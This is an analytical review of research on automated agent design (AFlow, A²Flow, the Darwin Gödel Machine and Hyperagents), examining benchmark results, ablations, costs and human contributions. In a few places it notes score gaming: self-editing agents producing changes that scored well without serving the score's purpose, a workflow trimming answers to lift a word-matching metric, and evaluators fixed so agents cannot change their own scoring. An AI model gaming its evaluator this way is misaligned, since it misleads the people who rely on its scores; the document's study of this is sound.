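AFlow averages 80.3, compared with 76.0 for self-consistency (the best hand-designed method) and 67.2 for Meta Agent Search. These gaps are 4.3 and 13.1 points, which the paper reports as relative improvements of 5.7% and 19.5%.

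The two largest gains over hand design are on MBPP (9.8 points) and MATH (5.4). The winning workflow on each can run code, while the hand-designed methods are general prompting techniques that don't run code as published. On MBPP, the Test operator also uses the first of each problem's own test cases, so the workflow can check and repair an answer before submitting it. An engineer with the same tools would probably have scored higher than these baselines.

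Self-consistency may have had another disadvantage. It takes a vote among several answers from the model, so it depends on those answers varying, but the researchers set GPT-4o-mini's temperature to 0, which makes its answers nearly identical each time. If they used that setting for the baselines too, voting would have made little difference.

The low scores for Meta Agent Search are also hard to interpret. They come from a rival team's run, and on MATH it scored 15 points below self-consistency, one of the methods Hu and colleagues put in its starting archive. A search that can fall back on its starting methods should rarely score so far below them.

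Still, AFlow's advantage over simple prompting has some outside support. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) also found that AFlow's workflows clearly beat manual baselines. The workflows did about as well, at lower cost, when a single agent carried out all the steps in one conversation.

The cost figures are for HumanEval and exclude the cost of the search. GPT-4o answered the test questions in single calls for $0.64 and scored 93.9%. DeepSeek-V2.5 reached the same score for $0.03 with a workflow that AFlow had found using GPT-4o-mini. The paper bases its claim of matching GPT-4o at 4.55% of the cost on this comparison. Most of the saving comes from DeepSeek's lower price, since DeepSeek answered the same questions in single calls for a total of about $0.013 and scored 88.6%. The workflow more than doubled that cost and added 5.3 points.

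It is more useful to compare methods on the same base model. With GPT-4o-mini, AFlow's workflow scored 94.7% and cost $0.05, while self-consistency scored 91.6% and cost $0.18. The difference in scores is about four problems, but the workflow cost less than a third as much.

Workflows carried over to other models with some loss. The one found with DeepSeek scored 90.8% when run on GPT-4o-mini, below self-consistency. On GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, both workflows matched or beat every hand-designed method.

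### The search without its operators

To see how much the supplied parts contribute, Zhang and colleagues removed the operators, leaving the meta agent with only Custom calls. On GSM8K the resulting workflow scored 93.1%, compared with 93.5% for the full system. They conclude that AFlow performs strongly without human-designed parts.

GSM8K was a poor benchmark for testing the effect of removing the operators, because a single model call already scored 92.7%, which left almost no room for them to help. The entire search gained only 0.8 points there, and removing the operators lowered the score by about four questions in a thousand. The researchers chose GSM8K because its size reduces random fluctuation. They didn't run the same test on MATH or MBPP, where the ability to run code seems to matter most.

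The workflow from that test solves each problem in three ways (algebra, a diagram and estimation), then has the model compare the answers and select one. The researchers call the ensemble surprising because they had removed the Ensemble operator. But in their standard prompt, they instruct the meta agent to consider methods "like review, revise, ensemble", and explain that an ensemble generates several answers and votes on them or combines them. Unless they changed the prompt for this test, they still gave the meta agent the idea of using an ensemble.

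Better evidence comes from a small trial on generating research ideas, where they did delete that advice from the prompt. The search still found a workflow that picks a promising idea, elaborates it, evaluates the proposal and revises it. Claude could evidently suggest a review without a reminder in the prompt, though the paper does not specify which operators were available.

The best workflow for MATH shows how supplied and new parts combine:

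| Step | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Write and run a Python program for the problem | Programmer operator |
| Turn the program's output into a worked solution, with the final answer in a box | Custom call, prompt by the meta agent |
| Solve the problem separately in detailed steps | Custom call, prompt by the meta agent |
| Solve it twice more with a shorter prompt | Custom calls in a loop, prompt by the meta agent |
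| Compare the four solutions and select one | Ensemble operator |

Claude contributed the arrangement and the three prompts. Combining a computed solution with reasoned ones is sensible because the two are likely to fail in different ways. The loop is less impressive because the same prompt gives nearly the same solution each time at temperature 0.

The first successful edit added Programmer and a call to format the answer. It raised the validation score from 48.7 to 52.4, more than half of the total 6.4-point gain. Adding an Ensemble to the blank template without Programmer lowered the score to 43.4. The prompts changed too, so this isn't a controlled test, but it suggests that the operators helped more on MATH than on GSM8K.

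### A²Flow: operators derived from examples

If hand-written operators are the weak point in AFlow's claim to automation, a model could write those as well. Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *A²Flow*, a project based mainly at Huawei, have DeepSeek-V3 derive them from solved examples in three stages:

1. For each example, the model writes a workflow in code and names the operations in it. On MATH this produced many narrow operators, such as one that finds factors and one that rounds sums of money.
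2. The model groups similar operators and discards unnecessary ones, leaving six on MATH.
3. The model merges these into broader ones. It does so along six separate paths with three rounds of refinement each, then combines the results. MATH ended up with Analyzer, Processor and Validator.

AFlow's search then builds workflows from the new operators. Zhao and colleagues also add a memory that gives each operator the output of all earlier steps, whereas AFlow normally passes on only the previous step's output.

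The A²Flow paper reports an average of 81.5 for A²Flow and 79.6 for AFlow on the same six benchmarks. This 1.9-point gap is probably too large, because the paper lists AFlow's HumanEval score as 90.9, whereas AFlow's own paper reports 94.7. With the original score, the gap shrinks to 1.2 points and AFlow is ahead on HumanEval. A²Flow's clearest gain is on DROP, where it scores 85.1 to AFlow's 80.6. Its best workflow there costs $0.51 to run over the test set instead of $1.37. On two interactive tests, ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) and TextCraft (a crafting game), A²Flow averages 38.4 and AFlow 32.2.

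These gains don't show that the derived operators are better than the hand-written ones. On MATH, the derived operators scored 53.9 without the memory and 58.5 with it, compared with 56.2 for AFlow. The memory is a human design, and the researchers did not try it with AFlow's operators, which might have gained just as much. The result does weaken the case that MATH needs the supplied Programmer, since each of the three derived operators is a model call with a one-sentence job description and no tool for running code.

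A²Flow removes the need for people to write operators for each new kind of task, but it still requires examples with expert solutions, and people wrote the prompts for each stage of the derivation. All three prompts give "execution, validation" as examples of what to extract, and most of the final sets contain some kind of validator or checker. This hint did not help on ALFWorld, where the search tried adding a Validator four times. One attempt raised the validation score by one task out of 33, and the other three cut it by at least half. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the model judging its own work, which is no substitute for feedback from the environment. The best ALFWorld workflow used only a planner and an executor.

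### The human inputs in AFlow

The search space is the most important of the seven human inputs here. In principle it includes any workflow that Python can express, but the meta agent makes one change per round for at most 20 rounds, must keep complexity below a set limit, and may not rewrite the prompts built into the operators. Designs that use the supplied parts are therefore much easier to reach than others.

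The seed agent, by contrast, is a nearly blank template. But Zhang and colleagues base the Ensemble operator on self-consistency and the Review and Revise operator on Self-Refine. Both methods are seeds in Meta Agent Search, so the human knowledge that was in the seeds there is in the search space here. Some of it is also in the search prompt, which recommends reviewing, revising and voting.

The evaluator gives the meta agent more information than in Meta Agent Search, because it includes the expected answers to questions the workflow got wrong. Claude used these answers partly to learn how the scoring works. The best HotpotQA workflow ends by shortening its answer to a name or brief phrase, which raises a score based on matching words even if the underlying answer is no more correct. This does improve the workflow's output, but it is weak evidence of better reasoning.

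The training of both models also matters, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote prompts for the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Some of the gain may come from Claude's knowledge of how to instruct a model, which it would have learned largely from human text. For the final results, people chose baselines that could not run code.

The choice of tasks favoured AFlow, because the operators suit questions, maths and short programs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism*, tested it on planning satellite image analysis. After learning from 248 examples, it scored 0.44 on choosing the essential tools, barely above the 0.42 scored by a simple prompt to think step by step. The researchers' own system, whose structure follows the order in which specialists do such work, scored 0.63 with the same base model. They had an interest in their system doing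 better, and they built their own version of AFlow for the comparison. Still, the result fits the pattern on MBPP and MATH, where knowledge people had built into the parts seems to have made much of the difference.

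## The Darwin Gödel Machine: a coding agent that edits its own code

In Meta Agent Search and AFlow, the meta agent designs other programs and never changes itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a coding agent that edits its own source code, so an edit that makes it a better programmer may also make it better at the next edit. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) reports that 80 rounds of self-editing raised its score on a software-repair benchmark from 20.0% to 50.0%. The best open-source agent that people had built around the same base model scored about the same.

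### From proof to testing

The name comes from an idea of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a theoretical machine that may rewrite any part of its own program, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a second program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the starting code, what its builders know about the environment, and a utility function that defines success. A typical utility function is the total reward r that the machine can expect from the present time t until the end of its life T:

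u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

The proof searcher generates possible rewrites, along with possible proofs that switching now gives higher utility than keeping the current program. When it finds a valid proof, the machine switches. Keeping the current program includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof also shows that waiting would be worse. Schmidhuber can therefore show that each rewrite is the best available, given the axioms and the utility function. The machine can also rewrite the proof searcher, and Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) stress in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, that this holds for every component. But somebody has to write the axioms and the utility function before the machine can start.

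To keep this guarantee, the machine must pass up every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. For a scaffold around a language model, that means practically all of them. Suppose an engineer gives a coding agent a tool for running tests. Whether the tool helps depends on what the model does with it, and nobody has axioms that predict this. Zhang and colleagues note that a testing tool tuned for one set-up may confuse the agent in another.

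The DGM therefore makes the change first, then runs the new agent on coding tasks and records its score. Scores are weaker evidence than proofs because they are noisy and cover only the chosen tasks. A search that always builds on the highest-scoring agent can also get stuck on a design that no single edit improves. To counter this, the DGM keeps an archive that includes weaker agents, since they might be ancestors of better ones. The "Darwin" in its name refers to this archive.

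Language models had worked on their own scaffolds before the DGM. STOP, the "Self-Taught Optimizer" of 2024, updates a meta agent based on the quality of the solutions its agents produce. Gödel Agent, from the same year, reads and patches its own code while it runs. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) reports that on one number puzzle, Gödel Agent stopped using the language model and wrote a search algorithm that solved every case. The most similar system to the DGM is SICA, a coding agent from 2025 in which the best version so far edits the shared code. Over 15 rounds, its score on 50 software-repair tasks rose from 17% to 53%, but it did no better than the bare model on reasoning tests. The DGM differs from all three mainly in its archive.

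### One iteration

The main experiment uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects. The agent receives a report and the project's code, and hidden tests decide whether its changes solve the problem. The archive begins with a single seed agent, and each iteration produces one new agent:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
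2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It then describes one improvement as a GitHub issue, the kind of request that programmers file on the code-sharing site GitHub.
3. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, receives this request as a coding task and carries it out on its own code. The edited version is the child.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code at all. If it can, it attempts 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the two best agents so far goes on to another 140, for a total of 200.
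5. The program adds the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, however low its score, and discards it otherwise.

Staging the tests saves money because a broken agent is tested on only 10 tasks. Step 5 prevents dead ends, since an agent that can no longer edit code could never repair itself.

The parent selection in step 1 gives each agent a weight:

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

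Here a is the agent's score as a fraction and n is the number of its children that can edit code. The first factor rises steeply as the score approaches 50%, and the second shrinks with every working child. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. Take an invented archive of three agents:

| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
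| Seed | 20% | 3 | 0.012 | 3% |
| Newcomer | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 71% |
| Best so far | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 26% |

Although the new agent scores 10 points below the best agent, it is the most likely to be chosen as a parent because it hasn't been used as one yet. The seed agent also keeps a small chance of being chosen, so the search can always return to it and start another branch.

### The seed agent and its instructions

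The seed agent has one short prompt and two tools. One tool runs shell commands. The other can view, create, or overwrite a file, but its description states that it can't view or edit only part of one. To change one line of a thousand-line file with this tool, the model has to write out all thousand lines again. Zhang and colleagues kept the seed simple to make any improvement easy to see. This also left some well-known improvements that were easy to make.

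The prompt for o1 is much more detailed. It explains how the agent's code is organised and how to define a new tool, and it includes advice that reads like an experienced engineer's notes. The advice is that tools should work in any repository, that no workflow should force the agent to use a tool because it already picks suitable ones, and that endless loops can leave the agent stuck. o1 then has to summarise the log, list possible improvements, choose one of high impact, think through how to build it, and write the issue. The prompt calls for general abilities and gives "better or new tools usable across any repository" as an example. The version for the second benchmark tells o1 to consider carefully whether to change a tool or the workflow, and nearly all the changes the DGM went on to make were to one of these.

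According to the paper's appendix, a separate model, o1, analyses the parent agent's logs and proposes the next feature, although the main text describes the parent as doing this itself. The researchers chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available. So o1, rather than the agent that edits itself, decides what to improve, under a prompt that people wrote and the agent cannot change.

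o1 also sees the benchmark's hidden tests for the failed task, which the agent never sees while solving it. In principle the answers could leak into the agent's code this way. The researchers inspected the logs and code changes and found no sign of it. The printed changes to the best agents support them, since they contain general tools and procedures and nothing about particular bugs.

### Scores on two benchmarks

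After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the seed. The second benchmark, Polyglot, has shorter exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust, most of which need a solution in only one file. On Polyglot, o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, attempted the tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still did the self-editing. The score on the 50 tasks used in the search rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues then ran both agents on the full benchmark, where the seed scored 14.2% and the best agent 30.7%.

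The gain on Polyglot thus shrank from 24.0 points to 16.5 when the evaluation included tasks that the search had not used. Some shrinkage is normal, because luck usually contributes to the top score when a search picks the best of many agents on 50 tasks. The SWE-bench result had no such check, since the same 200 tasks helped to select the agent and supplied its final score. The true SWE-bench gain is probably somewhat lower than 30 points, but luck cannot explain a gain that large, because the random error on 200 tasks is about 3.5 points.

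Confidence in SWE-bench Verified fell in 2026. In February, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Zhang and colleagues had chosen the benchmark believing that all of its tasks were solvable. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026).

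These faults matter less for comparing two scaffolds than for ranking models, because the seed and the final agent used the same model and faced the same faulty tests. But if the model had partly memorized a fix, a better editing tool might be all it needed to produce it, and some of the gain would then reflect recall. Zhang and colleagues consider Polyglot less likely to be in the training data, and the gain there is about half as large, but the two benchmarks differ in too many other ways for this to show whether recall contributed.

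### What self-editing and the archive contribute

Two ablations each remove one of the DGM's central ideas. In the first, the seed agent makes every edit, so the editor stays fixed, like the meta agent in Meta Agent Search. The second has no archive, and the search always continues from the latest agent that can still edit code. The researchers also tried a greedy version that always picks the best agent as the parent, as SICA does.

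| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Seed agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Seed agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |

With an editor that never improves, the search still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. More than half of the improvement was therefore possible without self-improvement, using only a competent model, a list of failures and a way to keep what worked.

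The remaining 11 and 10 points are the evidence for the more interesting claim, that better coding agents are better at editing themselves. The share of new agents that could still edit code also supports this claim. It was 51.3% (41 of 80) in the full DGM and 32.5% (26 of 80) when the seed made every edit. This evidence calls for some caution, because a search with more working agents also tests more of them. The full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and each ablation about $10,000. Three runs of the full DGM on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its result there is stable. Zhang and colleagues give no such figure for the ablations.

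Comparing the full DGM with the version that has no archive overstates the archive's value, because that version must build on its latest working agent even when the last edit made it worse. An engineer would go back to the best version, as the greedy search does. The greedy search scores within about 10 points of the DGM on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot, and these gaps are a fairer estimate of what the less successful ancestors contributed. The best agent's lineage shows how such ancestors can help. At iterations 4 and 56 the score dropped below the parent's, but later descendants scored higher than all the agents before them.

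This result is more favorable to archives than the one El and colleagues obtained for Meta Agent Search, perhaps because the DGM picks one agent and edits its code without reference to the others. An edit to working code keeps whatever was good about it, while a fresh design based on thirty examples may lose it.

### Transfer to other models and tasks

If the edits had merely fitted the scaffold to the habits of one model, they should be of little use to another. Zhang and colleagues put the finished agents on other models without further search:

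| Agent from | Base model | Seed agent | Best DGM agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench search | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench search | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot search | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot search | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The jump from 19.0% to 59.5% is the largest in the paper. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is newer and stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet it did no better with the seed scaffold. The seed evidently limited it, and the most likely cause is whole-file editing. So the 40-point gain partly reflects how poorly the seed suited this model, as well as how good the final scaffold is. The tasks were also the same ones used in the search, so only the model was new.

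On Polyglot, the agent raised the score by just over one point with either Claude model. Differences that small could easily be due to chance, though Zhang and colleagues count them as further evidence that the improvements carry over. More likely, this search fixed problems that o3-mini had with the seed and the Claude models mostly didn't.

Moving an agent to the other benchmark is a stricter test because all the tasks are new. The agent from the SWE-bench search scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the seed's 14.2% and close to the 30.7% of the agent developed there. The agent from the Polyglot search improved only slightly on the seed's SWE-bench score, with 24.5% compared with 20.0%. Another search used only Polyglot's Python tasks, and the resulting agent did about as well in the other languages as the agent from the search over all languages. These tests make it hard to argue that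 the DGM only memorised its benchmark. They also show that the value of an edit depends heavily on which model uses it.

### The changes it found

The paper prints every code change that led to the best agents. For SWE-bench there are six steps:

1. The agent checks whether its solution is empty or touches only test files, and if so tries again, up to three times.
2. The edit tool can show a chosen range of lines.
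3. The edit tool replaces one exact piece of text with another, and refuses if the text is missing or occurs more than once. This takes the place of overwriting whole files.
4. When the conversation grows too long for the model, the agent summarises the older part and carries on.
5. The agent produces up to three solutions, runs the project's existing tests on each, and selects the best.
6. Later attempts see the earlier ones with their test results, and a model judges between solutions only when their scores are tied.

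The Polyglot agent developed similarly. It makes up to three attempts, feeds an analysis of the test results into the next one, and has an edit tool that can insert text and undo changes.

Most of this was already familiar to people who wrote coding agents. SWE-agent (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) let a model view and edit files by line. Agentless (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) generated several patches and used existing tests to help choose among them. Zhang and colleagues themselves list memory and self-reflection among the usual building blocks of handcrafted agents. A closer match is the Polyglot agent's edit tool, which ended up with six commands: view, create, edit, str_replace, insert and undo_edit. All except edit, which it inherited from the seed, are also the commands of the text editor tool that Anthropic released for Claude in October 2024. The search rediscovered a human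 design, and the models may simply have recalled it. The check for empty solutions is less standard and looks like a direct response to failures in the logs.

Step 5 calls functions that run existing tests, score the results and break ties between candidate solutions, but none of the printed changes defines these functions. The first change to the main file shows two of them already imported. The seed's code therefore seems to have contained the parts for choosing among several solutions, although its main routine made only one attempt. Since o1 reads that code before it proposes anything, this step was probably a smaller advance than it appears. The models still had to connect the parts, and they did so unaided.

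Recalling a good idea is also not enough to make it work. Two agents in the archive tried to edit files in smaller pieces. One added separate modes for lines and tokens, with a check that rejected any edit that changed the file too much, and scored 23.3%. The other used the exact text replacement of step 3 and scored 40.5%. The DGM identified the better version by testing both, without human input on which to prefer. The agent that scored 40.5% became the ancestor of many later agents, including the best one.

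### Comparison with human-built agents

For SWE-bench, Zhang and colleagues compared the DGM to the highest-scoring open-source entry in April 2025 that the benchmark's organisers had checked, OpenHands with CodeAct v2.1. Both agents ran on the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of the 200 tasks given to both, OpenHands solved 51.0% and the DGM 50.0%, a difference of two tasks. The comparison slightly favours the DGM, because its agent was selected using those tasks in this experiment and OpenHands was not. The researchers acknowledge that closed-source agents scored higher still.

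On Polyglot, Zhang and colleagues compared the DGM with Aider, a popular coding assistant whose developers had tested it against this benchmark for over a year. The seed agent scored below Aider, and the best DGM agent scored far above it. The benchmark's public leaderboard gives an agent a second try after it sees the official test results, but Zhang and colleagues did not, arguing that real programming offers no such chance. This is reasonable, but it removes feedback that Aider normally gets on this benchmark, while the DGM's agent kept the extra attempts built into its own scaffold.

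The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. Testing accounts for most of the $22,000, since 60 tasks cost about $350 and testing 41 working agents on 60 tasks each comes to roughly $14,000. On Polyglot with o3-mini, 60 tasks cost about $5. The researchers note that companies pay whole teams of engineers to build competing agents. That is fair, although OpenHands and Aider are free to download. The better agents also cost more to run than the seed, because they make several attempts. None of the ablations gives the seed three attempts and a selector, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from clever design and how much from extra computation.

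### The parts it could not edit

In Schmidhuber's machine every component is open to change. In the DGM, only the coding agent's own repository is. People fixed four other parts that shape the search:

- the rules for admitting agents to the archive
- parent selection
- the evaluator, with its tasks, its hidden tests and the stages of testing
- the mechanism that writes improvement instructions, which consists of o1 and its prompt

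The base models' weights also stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues left the search rules unchanged to save computation. Judging a change to parent selection would require running a whole search under the new rule, and a single search takes two weeks.

There is some evidence that these human choices matter. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system by other researchers, keeps the general approach but selects parents by how well their descendants perform. Zhou reports that it scored 56.7% on 60 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 53.3% for the DGM. The difference is only two tasks, but the later system was also 2.4 to 6.9 times as fast. The improvement came from people rethinking the selection method, so human designers still deserve some of the credit.

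The fixed instruction mechanism also limits the kinds of task on which the DGM can improve itself. Getting better at the benchmark helps the agent edit itself because both tasks are programming. Getting better at writing poems would not help it edit its own code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call the fixed mechanism a bottleneck and make it editable. They find that earlier self-improving systems struggle outside coding unless people customise them.

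Optimising a score sometimes produced changes that scored well but did not serve the score's purpose. The search cannot detect this when the score is its only feedback, so people remain responsible for choosing what the evaluator measures and checking that it still measures that.

### What people supplied to the DGM

The choice of tasks matters more here than in Meta Agent Search, because coding is the one kind of task where getting better at the benchmark also makes the agent better at editing its own code. The selection was also narrow, since all 200 SWE-bench tasks come from three Python projects, and about three quarters come from one, the web framework Django.

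The evaluator is the largest human contribution that the agent could not have supplied itself. Programmers wrote the tests when they fixed the original bugs, and other people filtered the tasks. The system used the test results to select which agents to keep, and o1 used them to diagnose why an agent had failed. These results contain far more information than the single score Meta Agent Search returns, though AFlow's logs provide nearly as much.

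The search space placed almost no limit on what the DGM could become, since the agent can rewrite any part of its Python code. If the functions for testing and comparing solutions were there from the start, the supplied parts helped with one important step. The seed agent held very little knowledge about repairing software. A critic can object that it lacked partial editing, which anyone who had used a coding agent in 2025 could have predicted would help. Some of the gain from 20.0% therefore came from restoring abilities that the designers had deliberately left out. The result against OpenHands is the better measure of what the search achieved because it does not depend on the starting point.

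The prompt for o1 contains more human judgement than any other part of the search procedure. It steers the search towards general tools and warns against known mistakes, but it does not name any of the six changes. Parent selection is based on the theory that weak agents can have strong descendants, and the greedy ablation suggests that applying this theory added 8 to 10 points.

Most of the knowledge, including ideas such as retrying, summarising and running the existing tests, must have come from the base models' training, as in the earlier systems. The models applied these ideas to a particular program, identified what failed and built on what worked.

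For the final report, people chose the best of the 80 agents by its score on the tasks used in the search, and they picked the rivals to compare it with. They also tested it on the full Polyglot benchmark and reported the lower score in the paper's abstract.

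## Hyperagents: making the improvement procedure editable

The DGM can rewrite its own code, but not the prompt that tells o1 how to decide what needs improving. Zhang and colleagues argue in *Hyperagents* (March 2026) that adding another agent to improve that prompt would only move the fixed part up a level. People would have to write the new agent, and its design would limit the system just as the prompt did. An agent to improve the new agent would have the same problem, leading to "an infinite regress of meta-levels".

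Hyperagents lets the part of the system that makes the improvements edit itself. It did about as well as the DGM at coding and much better on two other kinds of task. Two of the systems in the experiments differ mainly in a prompt that people wrote, so comparing them measures quite directly what people contribute to an automated search.

### One program with two parts

A hyperagent is a single Python program that contains both a task agent and a meta agent. The meta agent may change any of the code, including its own. For example, it might add code that keeps a file of notes on which changes have worked. Its descendants inherit this code, so they can consult the notes before making their next change, and one of them may find a better way to organise the notes.

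The seed is very simple. Its task agent tells the model that it is an agent, passes on the task, and asks for a reply with a single field named "response". The meta agent's whole instruction is to modify any part of the codebase at a given location. By comparison, o1's prompt in the DGM was full of engineering advice. The meta agent's code also receives the location of earlier test results and the number of rounds left, but the printed instruction includes neither.

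The seed has a shell and a file editor that can replace an exact piece of text, insert lines and undo changes. The DGM's seed had none of these editing commands, so its searches had to develop them.

Each round works much as in the DGM, except that the parent's meta agent decides what to change instead of following instructions from a separate model. It has access to all earlier agents and their results, and it edits a copy of the whole program.

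Parent selection uses the DGM's formula but replaces the fixed midpoint of 0.5 with the average of the three best scores so far. This keeps the search favouring better agents once scores are high. With a midpoint of 0.5, agents scoring 0.8 and 0.9 get almost the same weight for their scores, 0.95 and 0.98. With a midpoint of 0.85, they get 0.38 and 0.62. Zhang and colleagues made this improvement themselves, since the hyperagents cannot edit the selection rule.

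### What stays fixed

The meta agent can change prompts, tools, memory, error handling, and the number and order of model calls. An appendix to the paper lists what it cannot change:

- the evaluator
- the task data
- the base model
- the number of rounds (each round also has a time limit)
- parent selection, except in one preliminary experiment

Zhang and colleagues fixed these parts for safety, to keep runs comparable, and to stop the program from raising its score by changing how it is scored. They point out that every real system has some fixed boundary, at least its hardware and its objective, and claim to have moved that boundary outward. Even if self-reference could end the regress in principle, people still wrote the level above the meta agent in this system.

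Zhou's *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* keeps the levels separate. A scaffold does the tasks, an "evolver" rewrites the scaffold, and a "meta-evolver" rewrites the evolver's strategy. Zhou deliberately keeps the code that runs the meta-evolver fixed. In one respect the model has more freedom than in Hyperagents, because it chooses which earlier version to build on. Both systems leave the evaluator to people.

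The preliminary experiment in *Hyperagents* shows what happens when the meta agent can also edit parent selection. The search began by picking parents at random, and the newest agent could rewrite the rule. These are the average test scores on paper review and robot rewards, two tasks described below, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Parent selection | Average test score |
|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 (0.407–0.432) |
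| Random at first, then editable | 0.491 (0.387–0.512) |
| Written by people | 0.532 (0.384–0.586) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that the human rule is better. The rules that the meta agent wrote are more revealing. Within the first few rounds of every run, it replaced random choice with a version of upper confidence bound selection, a well-known method from 2002. This adds a bonus to each agent's score:

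bonus = c × √(ln(N + 1) / (n + 1))

N is the number of children in the archive, n is the number of children the agent itself has, and c sets how much exploration counts. With 20 children in the archive, an agent with none gets a bonus of 1.74c and an agent with four gets 0.78c. Later versions added bonuses for diversity and recency, and explored more when scores stopped changing. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this complexity made the rules too sensitive. The model showed real ability in recognising what kind of problem it faced and recalling a standard solution, but humans had invented that solution.

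### The tests

Zhang and colleagues used four kinds of task:

- **Coding:** the Polyglot exercises, with the same base models and 80 rounds as in the DGM's experiment.
- **Paper review:** the agent reads an AI research paper and predicts whether a leading conference accepted it. The researchers used 100 papers each for training, validation and the final test.
- **Robot rewards:** the agent writes a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while it learns by trial and error. During the search the robot has to walk forward. In the final test it has to raise its torso as high as possible.
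- **Olympiad grading:** the agent marks solutions to competition maths problems, and its score is the share of marks that agree with those of human experts. The researchers reserved this task for testing whether improvement skills carry over.

"Hyperagents" reports the median of five runs for each method. In the three domains other than coding, Claude Sonnet 4.5 edited the agents' code, while GPT-4o reviewed the papers and o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, graded the maths. The search did not use the final test tasks for these domains, so this is a stricter test than the DGM's on SWE-bench.

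On the full Polyglot benchmark, Hyperagents rose from 0.084 to 0.267, while the DGM had gone from 0.142 to 0.307. The gains are similar, although Hyperagents had no prompt written for coding.

Paper review and robot rewards shared a single search of 100 rounds. The scores below are on the final test, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
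| Seed hyperagent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM, unmodified | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM, customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents, seed makes every edit | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Solution written by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

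### What a hand-written prompt contributed

The unmodified DGM failed at paper review because its prompt asks for a plan "that would improve the agent's coding ability". For the customised version, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the prompt to add the task agent's code, a description of the task and a report on the results, and to ask for an improvement to either agent.

This change raised the median score from 0.0 to 0.590. Both versions use the same search loop and neither can edit its own prompt, so the difference measures the effect of human work within a search setup. Most experiments on automated design do not measure this effect, because every version they compare benefits from the same human preparation.

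The new prompt specifies which program to improve and includes the relevant results. It contains no advice about judging papers or training robots, so people did not supply a solution through it, but the search mostly failed without the information they did supply.

The seed scored 0.0 because its replies were not in the format that the scoring program required, which the paper calls an "interface failure", so the score does not show that GPT-4o knew nothing about papers. Judging by notes that one hyperagent kept on its results, about half of the papers in its sample had been accepted, so a program that always answered "accept" in the right format would score about 0.5. Most of the step to 0.590 could therefore come from learning to use the right format, and only about 9 points from judging papers better than that program would. For Hyperagents, the corresponding figure is about 21 points.

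The same problem affects the version in which the seed makes every edit. Its median of 0.0 means that most runs had not produced a usable reviewer after 100 rounds, even with Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing the editing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that much of Hyperagents' gain comes from a better meta agent. They are probably right, but the starting point was very low. They describe this version as a replication of Meta Agent Search, but in the original, Hu and colleagues gave the meta agent a detailed prompt and a list of common mistakes. A fixed meta agent with even a short explanation of its job might have done much better.

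### The lead over the customised version

Hyperagents scored higher than the hand-customised DGM on both tasks, but neither difference is statistically significant. In paper review, the lower end of the Hyperagents interval is 0.590, which is also the customised DGM's median. The medians differ by 12 papers out of 100, and the choice of test papers alone gives each score a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points.

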